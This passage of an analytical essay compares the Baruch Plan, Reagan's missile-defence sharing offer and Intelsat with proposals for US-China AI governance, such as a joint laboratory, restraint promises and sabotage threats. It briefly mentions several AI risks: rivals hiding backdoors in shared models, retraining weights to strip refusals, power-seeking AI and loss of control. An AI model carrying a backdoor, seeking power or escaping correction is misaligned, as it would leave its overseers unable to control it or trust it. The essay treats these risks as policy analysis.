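One explanation is that the design was biased. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) presents the complaint that the Authority would decide by majority vote and that the majority "clearly belonged to the United States". The vote of ten to none makes this hard to dismiss. But Baruch does not deserve all the blame, because the consultants' original plan would also have required the Soviet Union to stop its programme while the United States still had bombs. Keeping the veto would have removed a smaller Soviet objection but not this one.

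Another explanation is that Stalin would have built a bomb whatever the Americans offered. He launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. Holloway finds that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, but says this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". He added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, which suggests that the American monopoly was part of Stalin's motive. No American offered to disarm first, so we cannot tell from the documents how Stalin would have responded.

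A third possibility is that the two governments distrusted each other too much for any design to work. The United States was bringing its soldiers home quickly and wanted the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb, the Americans insisted on an agreement before they made any reductions, while the Soviets wanted a ban before any serious talks. Breaking a plan into stages can make each step less risky, but the United States would still eventually have had to give up its last bomb, and the Soviet Union to stop its programme.

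Stalin's early decision is the best documented of these explanations, and the American timetable gave him little reason to reconsider. The Soviet programme took four years from August 1945 to reach its first test. Barnard and colleagues expected their plan to take "a period of years" to come fully into operation once negotiated. A country that can catch up in four years has little reason to join a scheme that would take longer to make it safe.

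### A joint laboratory for AI

Goldstein and Salib want both superpowers to get powerful AI at the same time, so that neither has reason to fear second place or to attack before it loses. They do not think disarmament would work, because a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up the medicines and economic growth it might have brought, whereas a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals. The 1946 consultants could separate dangerous uses of atomic energy from safe ones, but the same frontier model can serve both armies and hospitals. Sharing AI is easier than sharing atomic energy in one respect, because the leader can help the other country catch up by copying a file, while the Authority would have had to build plants.

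Goldstein and Salib propose merging the staff, knowledge and intellectual property of a leading laboratory from each country. In their example, OpenAI and China's DeepSeek would become "OpenSeek". Both governments would put their AI investment into it, so that it had the best-paid researchers and the most computing power in the world. It would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions suited to each country's politics and values. The two countries would split inference compute (the computing power that runs finished models) roughly equally. Secrets leak when researchers from rival companies talk at parties, and in a joint laboratory this would help both sides keep up.

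If both countries had the same model and equal computing power, neither would win or lose, so in the spending contest described earlier each would put almost no effort into racing. But this holds only if neither can get ahead in some other way.

### Secret projects and slow partners

Under the 1946 plan, any national plant making bomb material would have been illegal. The consultants thought a full bomb programme, from the mine to the weapon, was too large to hide. Goldstein and Salib rely on the joint laboratory being better than its competitors and do not propose closing them. An American company could therefore train a better model openly, and its government could use that model without telling China. Anthropic and OpenAI were already testing unreleased models when they found the encryption weaknesses.

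A secret project could start with the joint laboratory's latest model and improve it. The other country would still have the shared model, so it would be behind only by those improvements. The 1946 consultants wanted to provide the same kind of protection by spreading the plants. This protection would weaken if AI sped up AI research so much that a few months of secret work produced a large improvement.

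The two governments could copy the 1946 rule and ban all large training runs outside the laboratory, so that any such run would be a violation, whatever its purpose. That would stop some of the most valuable American companies from competing at the frontier. The ban would also be hard to maintain. The consultants could build their plan around uranium because they saw no sign that anything would replace it, but AI has no equally stable ingredient. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They also cite a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. The Authority would have covered the whole world, but a laboratory belonging to two countries would leave out most of those 37.

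The laboratory would also have to stay ahead of private companies, and large international projects are often slow. ITER, a fusion energy project in which rival powers share the costs, is nine years behind schedule, and private companies are on track to overtake it, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). If a joint AI laboratory also fell behind, each government would turn to its own companies and the race would resume.

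Microsoft Research Asia, which Bill Gates set up in 1998, is a more encouraging example of American and Chinese collaboration. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI. But ventures of this kind also significantly helped China's technology industry, and the laboratory's first head later founded a Chinese AI company. American officials who want to keep a lead could see this as a reason not to set up a joint laboratory.

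### Theft and sabotage

American atomic secrets were leaking before the UN talks began. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, helped draw up requests for information and assessed what Klaus Fuchs and other spies sent back, according to the Wilson Center. The diplomats were arguing about when to release knowledge that Moscow already had in part. Similarly, the United States would give up less by sharing a frontier model if China could steal it anyway.

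Each partner could harm the other through the joint laboratory, even though neither would need to steal its models. Bucknall and colleagues warn that even cooperation on AI safety could let a rival hide backdoors in shared systems, learn national security secrets or gain more capability than its partner. Combining two frontier laboratories would create the same risks on a much larger scale. Even an unfounded suspicion of a backdoor might lead an army to refuse to depend on the shared model, which would give its government a reason to fund a separate one.

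### Who would go first

Goldstein and Salib describe the finished laboratory but not the transition to it, and the 1946 talks failed over the transition. The consultants' distinction between knowledge and physical plants also applies to AI. Once China had a model's weights and the methods used to train it, the United States could not take them back. If the partnership collapsed, the United States would still have its own data centres, much as it would have kept its atomic plants. But an equal split of inference compute would remove part of that reserve.

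Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has five units of computing power for running models and China has one. To split them equally, the United States must give China two units. If it shares the model first and the computing power later, China can run only a fifth as many copies in the meantime. China would be in a better position than the Soviet Union was in 1946, because it would have the model from the start, but it might still feel unsafe. If the United States hands over the computing power first, it loses two fifths of its supply before it knows whether China is running a secret project.

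The two sides could move in small steps, with the United States transferring perhaps a quarter of a unit at a time. Either could stop if it caught the other cheating, and if the arrangement collapsed after the first step, the United States would lose only a twentieth of its computing power. But this works only if each side can tell whether the other is cheating.

### Checking what the other side is doing

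Barnard and colleagues argued that people who develop a technology make the best inspectors of it. A joint laboratory would have this advantage, because its staff would know what a large training run requires and how fast a good team should make progress. But they could watch other sites only if both governments let them in. Rendall and colleagues point out that even if countries could verify limits on AI, they might not accept the necessary monitoring.

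Bucknall and colleagues suggest that verification may be an especially suitable area for rivals to research together. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify compliance with nuclear agreements during the Cold War, which helped later arms control. American and Chinese researchers could develop similar methods for AI before their governments agreed to share a model.

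Official cooperation between the US and China was still limited when Bucknall and colleagues wrote in 2025. The two governments had held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons under human control. Academics had gone much further, with American and Chinese researchers collaborating more with each other than those of any other two countries.

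### The three risks of a race

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers: a country could lose the race, the race could cause a war, or people could lose control of AI. They discuss proposals to put advanced AI research under an international monopoly like the one planned in 1946, and conclude that these proposals face some of the obstacles that have long hindered international control of atomic energy.

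A joint laboratory would reduce the first danger most, because neither superpower would be far behind. It would only partly reduce the second. Rendall and colleagues worry that a race would encourage governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons and would make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to turn into war. Sharing a model would ease the fear of a sudden shift in power, but it would not stop either side from automating those decisions.

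The laboratory could reduce the third danger by giving its researchers more time, since they would have no close rival to beat. But one mistake could affect both countries, because their versions would come from the same base model. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if more ambitious plans fail. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has reason to share a way of preventing it. In the early 1960s, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised people from setting off a nuclear weapon. Rendall and colleagues suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing forums on AI safety as an early step. One country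 could also share its findings without waiting for the other.

Such research would do little to make falling behind less dangerous, since a country with well-controlled but weaker AI would still fear a rival with a large lead. It may also be harder to share than the nuclear devices were, because some AI safety methods also improve a model's performance, whereas those devices did not make a bomb more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A country in the lead might therefore withhold some of its safety research to stay ahead.

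## A leader's promise to share or hold back: Reagan's missile defence offer and proposals for AI

A joint laboratory would give both rivals a powerful system at the same time. A leader that wants to build the system alone can still try to reassure its rival by promising either to share the system once it works or never to use it to attack. In 1985 and 1986 President Ronald Reagan promised to share American defences against nuclear missiles with the Soviet Union, but its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not believe him.

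### What Reagan offered

In 1983 Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles, partly from space. Critics called it "Star Wars". A working shield could frighten other countries even if its owner meant only to defend itself, because a country that can stop retaliation has less to fear from attacking first. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed the superpowers only very limited defences.

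Reagan raised the idea of sharing missile defences when he first met Gorbachev, in Geneva in November 1985. He said afterwards that whichever country developed a defence should share it "so we could get rid of the nuclear weapons", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Sees Hope on Arms Control*. The National Security Archive (2005), which publishes declassified documents, adds that he suggested opening the laboratories.

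His officials struggled to turn this into a plan. In December 1985 his science adviser, Jay Keyworth, proposed that the two countries jointly control defences in space. The national security adviser, John Poindexter, reported in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that an official study had found serious flaws in the proposal. The Soviets might secretly tamper with the system to make it fail, or learn enough about it to defeat it. The study also listed conditions for any sharing plan, which had to show Moscow that the United States wanted no advantage and comply with American rules on technology transfer. Those rules existed largely to keep advanced technology away from the Soviets, so few plans could have met both conditions.

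Reagan outlined a simpler plan in June 1986. He thought the Soviets opposed SDI because they "genuinely believe that we seek a first-strike advantage", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on that month's meetings. Under his plan, each side would continue its research and invite the other to watch its tests. Neither would deploy a shield until they had agreed to cut their missiles. Once joint tests showed that a shield worked, its owner would share it with the other side and eventually with "all responsible nations of the world".

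Reagan took this plan to Reykjavik in October 1986. If tests showed that a system was practical, the United States would be obliged to share it, and the two sides would have two years to negotiate how to share it and how to eliminate ballistic missiles. He added that a treaty signed then would bind later presidents, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986).

That afternoon, Gorbachev replied that he could not take the idea of sharing seriously. The United States would not give his country oil drilling equipment or even milk factories, he said, so handing over its most advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan answered that he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev doubted that Reagan knew what the project contained, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

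Reagan tried again the next morning, saying that the United States would share the technology "out of our own self-interest", since it would threaten nobody if everyone had it. Gorbachev wanted to be sure that neither side could act secretly while they gave up their weapons, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that session.

### Why the promise was hard to believe

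Savranskaya and Blanton (2006), in *The Reykjavik File*, call Reagan's offer "apparently sincere", but a later president would probably have had to honour it. Poindexter had told a White House meeting in June that Reagan's vision of SDI could not be achieved before his term ended, according to notes by the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*. The later president would have had to give Moscow a shield when only the United States had one, and the Soviets would by then have had much less power to insist on it.

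American officials wanted to bind later governments, mainly to protect the SDI programme. Secretary of State George Shultz asked how to "lock in SDI", and Reagan thought that a treaty on testing and sharing would do it. A future president would have found it much easier to keep the parts of such a treaty that allowed a shield than the part that required sharing it.

Reagan's public promises added to the problem. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for the last meeting, he told Gorbachev that he had promised the American people not to give up SDI, and that right-wing critics were already "kicking his brains out". He did not mention any Americans who would punish a president for failing to share SDI.

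Gorbachev proposed that both countries eliminate their strategic nuclear weapons over ten years and, starting immediately, test space defences only in laboratories during that period. Reagan wanted to test outside laboratories and to be free to deploy a shield after the ten years. Gorbachev said he was being asked to accept a system that could destroy the Soviet nuclear force. Reagan answered that after ten years there would be no missiles left to destroy. The talks broke down over whether the agreement should include the word "laboratories".

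Reagan's answer left the Soviets with a timing problem, because they would have dismantled their missiles before they received a shield. The Americans would have dismantled theirs too, but Gorbachev had already asked what would happen if the missiles were gone and nuclear bombers remained. The final American text covered only ballistic missiles in the second five years, although Reagan then said he would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons.

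Still, Gorbachev may have refused partly because he did not need SDI. He told Reagan that it did not worry him militarily and that the Soviet response would be different in kind. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, his scientists had told him that extra warheads and decoys could defeat missile defences cheaply. A country that falls behind in AI might have no such cheap countermeasure, and might accept a doubtful promise because it has no better option.

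During the overnight talks between officials, the Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov said that the American position required "an exceptional level of trust". Savranskaya and Blanton think that if Gorbachev had simply accepted Reagan's offer, the United States would have come under pressure to deliver, with public opinion in favour and much of the military and foreign policy establishment against.

The people behind a promise can lose power quickly, as soon happened here. On 30 October Gorbachev told colleagues that he could accept some tests outside laboratories, though not in space. By then the Iran-Contra scandal was about to break. Poindexter lost his job over it, and his successor had no interest in such ambitious plans. The American military also objected that giving up ballistic missiles would require much more spending on conventional forces.

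### A promise not to attack

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a leader that keeps its AI but promises not to "trample" other countries, meaning not to use the AI to threaten their survival. Using the United States as their example, they argue that the promise would serve American interests, because a country that expects to be at a rival's mercy may launch a preventive attack while it still can, even at the risk of nuclear war.

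Researchers disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. Patell and Guest put Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang at the high end of the range and a group including Zachary Burdette at the low end. The leader might also start the war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might fight to secure AI's advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals.

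In Patell and Guest's model, a leader's promise works only if the rival expects to lose less by waiting than by attacking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rival would lose 20 by attacking now and 100 by being trampled later. If it sees more than a 20% chance of being trampled, its expected loss from waiting is more than 20, so it does better to attack. The leader therefore has to convince it that the chance is below 20%.

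A leader's promise to share or hold back faces two problems. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that the promise must still hold after the leader has become far stronger. A penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer. The second, the type shift problem, is that the leader's intentions may change. Voters may choose a more aggressive government, or the same officials may want more once they can get it. Reagan's offer faced both problems, since a different president would have had to keep it from a stronger position.

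### What an aggressive leader could imitate

To make a promise believable, a restrained leader has to do something that an aggressive leader would not do, or that would prevent an aggressive leader who did it from attacking later. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of costly signal, which are actions that make a promise easier to believe because they require a sacrifice, and then consider ways to make an attack impossible.

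In the examples below, domination is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. A preventive war would reduce either leader's payoff by 20.

**Tying hands** means making a promise that a government would be harmed by breaking, usually through damage to its reputation. Making the promise carries no penalty, so an aggressive leader can make it too, wait until it is strong enough and then break its word. If breaking the promise gains the leader 100 and the damage to its reputation is worth 30, it still comes out 70 ahead. If the damage is worth more than 100, even an aggressive leader keeps its word, so the rival is safe without knowing which kind of leader it faces. Patell and Guest doubt that reputation would matter that much. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it, and other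 countries would have little power to punish a dominant one.

**Sunk costs** are payments the leader makes now and never gets back, such as a large gift to a global health fund. They don't prove good intentions, because an aggressive leader would pay more than a restrained one to avoid a preventive war. The restrained leader would pay up to 20, the cost of the war, while the aggressive leader would pay up to 120, because peace would also let it win the 100 from domination. Any payment large enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore deter the restrained one too.

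**Installment costs** are payments that the leader must make later whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a base abroad. An aggressive leader can take on these costs too, just as a peaceful one can, because it pays the same amount whether or not it attacks. It might also stop paying once nobody could make it continue.

**Reducible costs** are costs that the leader bears in advance but recovers if it keeps its promise, much like a tenant's deposit. An aggressive leader can put down the deposit too, but it then has a reason to behave well. If the deposit is worth 120 and an attack would gain the leader 100, attacking leaves it 20 worse off than keeping its word, so it holds back. But if AI has made the world so much richer that domination is worth 1,000, the leader comes out 880 ahead even after losing its deposit, so it attacks.

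In this model, a deposit works only if it is at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise. The two sides would have to agree on its size years before anyone knew how large that gain would be. The deposit could also become too small if a new government valued domination more than the old one had.

**Foreclosure guarantees** would make trampling extremely difficult or impossible. The leader could build AI that lacks the necessary abilities, such as designing decisive new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. It could also train its AI to refuse such work, whoever asked. An aggressive leader could not make a real guarantee without giving up the chance to attack, but it could fake one if others had no way to check.

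Such guarantees are hard to build as well as to check. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably. An AI that refuses to design weapons might still do general scientific research that leads to them, or help build a successor that does not refuse. Patell and Guest consider making each generation of AI pass on the same limits to the next, but warn that this could make mistakes in an AI's goals much harder to correct. Someone could also use this method to make bad principles permanent.

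### Checking the promise

A rival would have to verify that the AI systems it knew about were unable or unwilling to overpower it, and that there were no powerful systems it did not know about. Methods for testing known systems are still at an early stage, and the leader might refuse thorough tests in case they revealed how to build better AI. Even a system that passed might not stay safe, because anyone with a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

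Ruling out secret systems could require foreign inspectors to track large amounts of computing power across the United States. Inspectors at the laboratories proposed at Reykjavik would have had an easier job in at least one respect, because a shield in space would eventually have needed tests and launches that others could see, while a hidden AI system could be ready for use without leaving its data centre.

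Patell and Guest suggest several steps that require no technical breakthrough. American companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI should behave. The United States could appoint military leaders with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand more oversight of secret AI weapons. But that oversight might reveal that such weapons were coming and make the race worse.

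Congress could also take more control over the decision to attack. Presidents have sometimes used limited force without asking Congress first, reporting within 48 hours and stopping within 60 days. An AI-enabled attack might be over well before the 60 days ended. One bill to strengthen Congress's role covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week, so it might not have covered a short attack by machines. Patell and Guest also want tighter rules on covert action, since a president can sometimes keep most members of the intelligence committees uninformed for long periods.

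A determined president could ignore or reverse many of these steps. They would still make an attack slower and more visible, and together they might reassure a rival that was not already convinced the president intended to attack.

### Deposits, defensive weapons and kill switches

Patell and Guest also offer more speculative ideas that would give the United States less control over the decision. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept these ideas today and do not claim that it should.

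One idea is escrow, in which an independent third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the leader keeps its promise. If the third party returned it on a fixed date, the leader could wait and attack the next day. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips to avoid this. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely as long as it attacked no one. If it did attack, the host country could seize or destroy them.

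A powerful leader might take the chips back by force, which would make a deposit less useful. If the leader had an even chance of recovering the deposit of 120 in the earlier example, it would expect to lose only 60 by attacking, so a gain of 100 would again make the attack worthwhile. The holder could reduce the chance of recovery by destroying the chips as soon as an attack began. To recover them, the leader would then have to strike the holder and the victim at the same time.

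Another idea is active shields, by which Patell and Guest mean the leader's own weapons, built so that they can be used only for defence. Reagan, by contrast, wanted to give his rival a shield. An active shield might be a missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace. A weapon that fires only after an enemy attack would be harder to design, because it would need to detect whether an attack had really happened. Its owner might fake an attack to unlock it, or an enemy might hide one to keep it locked. Such weapons would also have to make up a large enough share of the arsenal, since a leader with plenty of ordinary weapons could attack with those instead.

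Automatic degradation would punish the leader without waiting for anyone to decide. For example, if sensors detected an American first strike, the system might cut power to important military data centres. Under a roughly similar rule in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, UN sanctions returned automatically if a participant reported a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But an automatic system can be wrong, and an enemy might try to trigger it with false evidence. The larger the punishment, the more reason the leader would have to worry about both risks.

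### When partial reassurance is enough

These measures look weak if a rival is certain that the United States will gain an overwhelming lead and use it. Patell and Guest think a real rival would be much less certain. It might doubt that such a lead is possible, that the United States would gain one, or that the United States would want to use it.

The rival in the earlier example attacks if it sees more than a 20% chance of being trampled. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that a decisive lead is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 90% chance that the United States would use it to trample the rival. Together these give a 27% chance of being trampled, so the rival attacks. If diplomacy and new laws lower the last estimate from 90% to 60%, the overall chance falls to 18% and the rival waits, even though it still thinks the United States would probably abuse a decisive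 lead. A rival that was certain that a decisive lead was possible and that the United States would get it would wait only if it was at least 80% confident of American restraint.

The promise might not need to be permanent either. A rival that expects to catch up in five years needs protection only until then. Patell and Guest suggest that even a deposit with an end date could help, because it would give the two countries time to negotiate or the rival time to improve its own AI.

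A neutral coalition could also reduce the danger by limiting the rival's loss if it is trampled. If the coalition's help cut that loss from 100 to 60, the rival would attack only if it saw more than a 33% chance of being trampled. The rival with the original estimate of 27% would then wait, even though it trusted the United States no more than before. The coalition could therefore complement the leader's promises, which make trampling less likely, by reducing the harm if it happens anyway.

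### Threatening sabotage instead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, relies on threats, whereas Patell and Guest rely on reassurance. Its central idea is "mutually assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), which Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr explain in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and this threat is supposed to stop states from trying.

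This avoids the timing problem in Reagan's offer because the laggard can act while the leader is still vulnerable, rather than having to trust a stronger leader later. Patell and Guest write that Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued in a later article that states could not trust rivals to refrain from using superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that the article did not address whether a state could deliberately build such trust.

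The disadvantage is that sabotage may be too tempting. If the rival would lose only 5 from sabotage, compared with 20 from a war, the same calculation favours sabotage once the rival sees more than a 5% chance of being trampled. Reassurance that lowered its estimate from 27% to 18% would prevent a war but not sabotage. This assumes that sabotage works and that the rival's losses stay small. If the victim strikes back, the rival may end up in the war it was trying to avoid. There is already a precedent for physical attacks on computing centres, since Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

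The threat also has to be neither too weak nor too easily set off. The laggard needs to know when the leader is getting close to dominance, and the leader needs to know which projects would provoke an attack. Otherwise the laggard might sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

Michael Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to become more resilient and better able to counter AI-enabled attacks, however the race develops. Resilience has an advantage over promises and threats because a country can improve its own defences without trusting its rival or attacking it. A coalition could offer similar protection to countries that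 cannot build good enough defences alone.

### Whether a coalition solves the problem or inherits it

Coalition members that already had a working AI system would not have to wait for the leader to deliver one, as Gorbachev would have had to wait for Reagan's missile defence. But AI goes out of date quickly, so a coalition that relied on the leader for each new version would need a new promise every time. The leader could stop sharing just when its lead had become dangerous.

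A coalition of middle powers might promise to help whichever superpower fell behind. If it kept its AI to itself until then, the trailing superpower would have to trust the coalition to act against a much stronger rival, perhaps years later and under new governments. Gorbachev had similar doubts about Reagan's offer to share missile defences. The coalition could make its promise more believable by handing over defensive tools in advance, although the leading superpower might object.

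A coalition's members might also host chips belonging to both superpowers as a deposit in an escrow scheme, and seize those of whichever one attacked. Both superpowers would have to believe that the coalition would judge them by the same standard and would risk retaliation. A coalition that depended on American chips or protection would struggle to convince China of this.

If the coalition built powerful AI of its own, other countries would have to consider whether it might use that AI against them. Requiring all members to agree before any offensive use would help with the type shift problem. If each of five members had an independent 30% chance of turning aggressive, the chance of all five turning aggressive would be about one in 400. In practice the risk would be higher, because allies often change their minds together.

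The same rule would make the coalition less reliable as a protector. If each of the five members independently had a 10% chance of refusing to help a threatened country, the chance that at least one would block the help would be 41%. The coalition could avoid this by giving every member its own copy of the defensive system to use without a vote. But then an aggressive government could try to turn its copy into a weapon, and the others could not easily take it back.

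## A shared system led by one state: Intelsat and "Intelsat for AGI"

In 1964, two decades before Reagan offered to share a missile shield that did not yet exist, the United States began sharing communications satellite technology, in which it already led. It and its allies set up Intelsat, an international body that owned and ran the satellites. The allies got a working system and some say in running it, while the United States kept most of the votes. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest that countries could build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a similar way. The paper comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI.

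### How Intelsat worked

The American government wanted a quick win in the space race. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and the first human into space, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites. The government also expected the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private system serving only rich countries, and it wanted to reach poorer ones before they turned to communism. According to Forethought, no ally pressed for a shared system, and the United States committed to one without consulting its allies.

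Under the 1964 agreement (reproduced by the Philippine Supreme Court E-Library), members paid for the satellites together and owned them in "undivided shares", so a country that paid 5% of the cost owned 5% of every satellite. Members could also use the system, see all its inventions and technical data free of charge, earn a profit on their investment, and own the ground stations on their territory. COMSAT, a private American company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system.

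A country's votes depended on how much it was likely to use the satellites, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. That gave the United States about 61% of the votes. Its share would shrink as others joined, but newcomers together could never hold more than 17%. The American share therefore could not fall below 83% of 61%, or just over half.

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes on top of the American ones. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so at least one European country had to agree. But for some of these decisions, including budgets and contracts, the requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions, but the United States could eventually pass them with the votes of the other three countries.

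The arrangement worked quickly. The founders signed the agreement two years after Congress created COMSAT, and they launched a satellite in 1965. The system reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

### How the American share fell

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They accepted American control partly because the 1964 terms were temporary, and everyone expected Europe to be in a stronger position when the two sides negotiated again.

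Those negotiations began in 1969. Of the 79 member states, 73 approved the resulting agreement and none opposed it, according to the American Presidency Project. From 1973 the agreement capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system. It also moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979 and made it easier for groups of countries to have their own satellites. The United States had given up later influence in return for speed and for control over early choices, such as using a type of satellite that worked with cheaper ground stations.

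Intelsat then gradually lost its dominance to national and regional satellites and undersea fibre-optic cables. Competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, and because its rules required it to charge all countries the same, it had to cut prices in poor countries too. Rich members lost interest, and after the Cold War, the United States had less reason to subsidise its popularity abroad. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

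An AI leader may be less willing to accept a falling share. Forethought acknowledges that the 1964 bargain made sense because American dominance was likely to fade, whereas an American lead in AI might grow. If it did, the allies could be in a weaker position when the two sides renegotiated than when they signed.

### Intersputnik

The United States invited the Soviet Union to take part, but without much enthusiasm. It first proposed talks in February 1963, and Moscow accepted a year later. The State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, a collection of contemporary documents, shows that its legal adviser, Abram Chayes, then recommended waiting until June, when the talks with Europe would be so far along that "the risks of Soviet participation would be minimal". In Geneva, the Soviet delegates objected to an American majority based on telephone calls. The Americans replied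 that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years.

If the Soviet Union had joined in 1964, it would have had 0.5% of the votes, according to the CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972). Moscow also saw the aim of a "single" global system as a threat to its own satellites, and it complained that the membership rules kept out East Germany, North Vietnam, North Korea and China.

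In 1967 the Soviet Union proposed a rival network, Intersputnik, in which every country would have one vote. It presented the idea to the United Nations in August 1968, the month it invaded Czechoslovakia. Nine countries, all communist, signed the agreement in 1971, when Intelsat had 83 members. The CIA expected Moscow to make the important decisions despite the equal votes, since it was the only member that could build and launch satellites.

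Intersputnik was always much smaller than Intelsat, but it gave some countries an alternative. In 1981, the first ten minutes of a television broadcast cost 990 gold francs (an accounting unit) on Intersputnik and 2,500 on Intelsat, according to Downing's *Cooperation and Competition in Satellite Communication*. When India's American-built satellite failed in the early 1980s, the Soviet Union let India use one of its own free for nearly a year. Intersputnik had 14 members by 1984 and still exists.

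The Soviet Union was willing to share satellites with the United States on better terms. In the early 1970s the two governments agreed to run their emergency hotline through both Soviet and Intelsat satellites, and worded the agreement so that the Soviet Union didn't have to deal with Intelsat formally. The Soviet Union also joined Inmarsat, set up in 1979 to provide satellite links for ships, with a 14% stake, second only to the American 23%. This suggests that it objected at least as much to its tiny share of Intelsat as to working with the United States, although relations had also improved since 1964.

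### Whether Intelsat reduced competition

For about a decade, Intelsat reduced competition among its members to run satellites. It did much less to reduce competition to build them. In 1967 France and West Germany, both founding members, merged their national programmes to build a satellite called Symphonie. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) concluded that the two countries wanted to catch up with American industry and avoid a minor role in Intelsat. By 1970 the expected cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million.

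Their complaint about industry was reasonable. Firms outside the United States got no contracts for Intelsat's first generation of satellites, 3% of the work on the second and 6% on the third. They got between 28% and 37% on the fourth, and the CIA thought building Symphonie had helped. Members could gain more from the shared project by showing that they might manage without it.

Washington tried to use its control of rockets to protect Intelsat. In 1965 President Johnson approved a directive against helping other countries develop competing communications satellites, according to a chapter in NASA's *Beyond the Ionosphere*. France and West Germany had planned to launch their Symphonie satellites on a European rocket, but it failed, so they had to ask NASA. NASA launched the two satellites in 1974 and 1975 on condition that nobody used them commercially, according to Inventing Europe's *The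 unfinished Symphonie*. The American restrictions delayed a competitor, but doubts about American launches then helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane, which went on to win most of the commercial launch market.

Intelsat did almost nothing to reduce competition between the blocs. The United States had created it partly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which responded with its own network. The rivalry stayed fairly mild because having worse television links did not put a country in danger of conquest. Intelsat is therefore useful evidence of how a leader might share a technology with its allies, but weak evidence of how a rival would react if its security were at stake.

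### The plan for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the model into a detailed proposal with a draft treaty. The note is explicitly tentative and comes from a line of research that Forethought does not plan to continue. It defines AGI more strictly than some writers do, requiring that the AI also be cheaper than people at essentially every economically useful task.

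The nine founding members of "Intelsat for AGI" would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan, which is even more important to that industry, would not be a founder, because its presence might put China off joining. China could join later but not as a founder, on the assumption that the United States would refuse to accept it as one.

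| Owner | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

Owners would have votes in proportion to their stakes, except for companies and individuals, which would have no votes. The American share would therefore be lower than it was in Intelsat at first, but still a majority.

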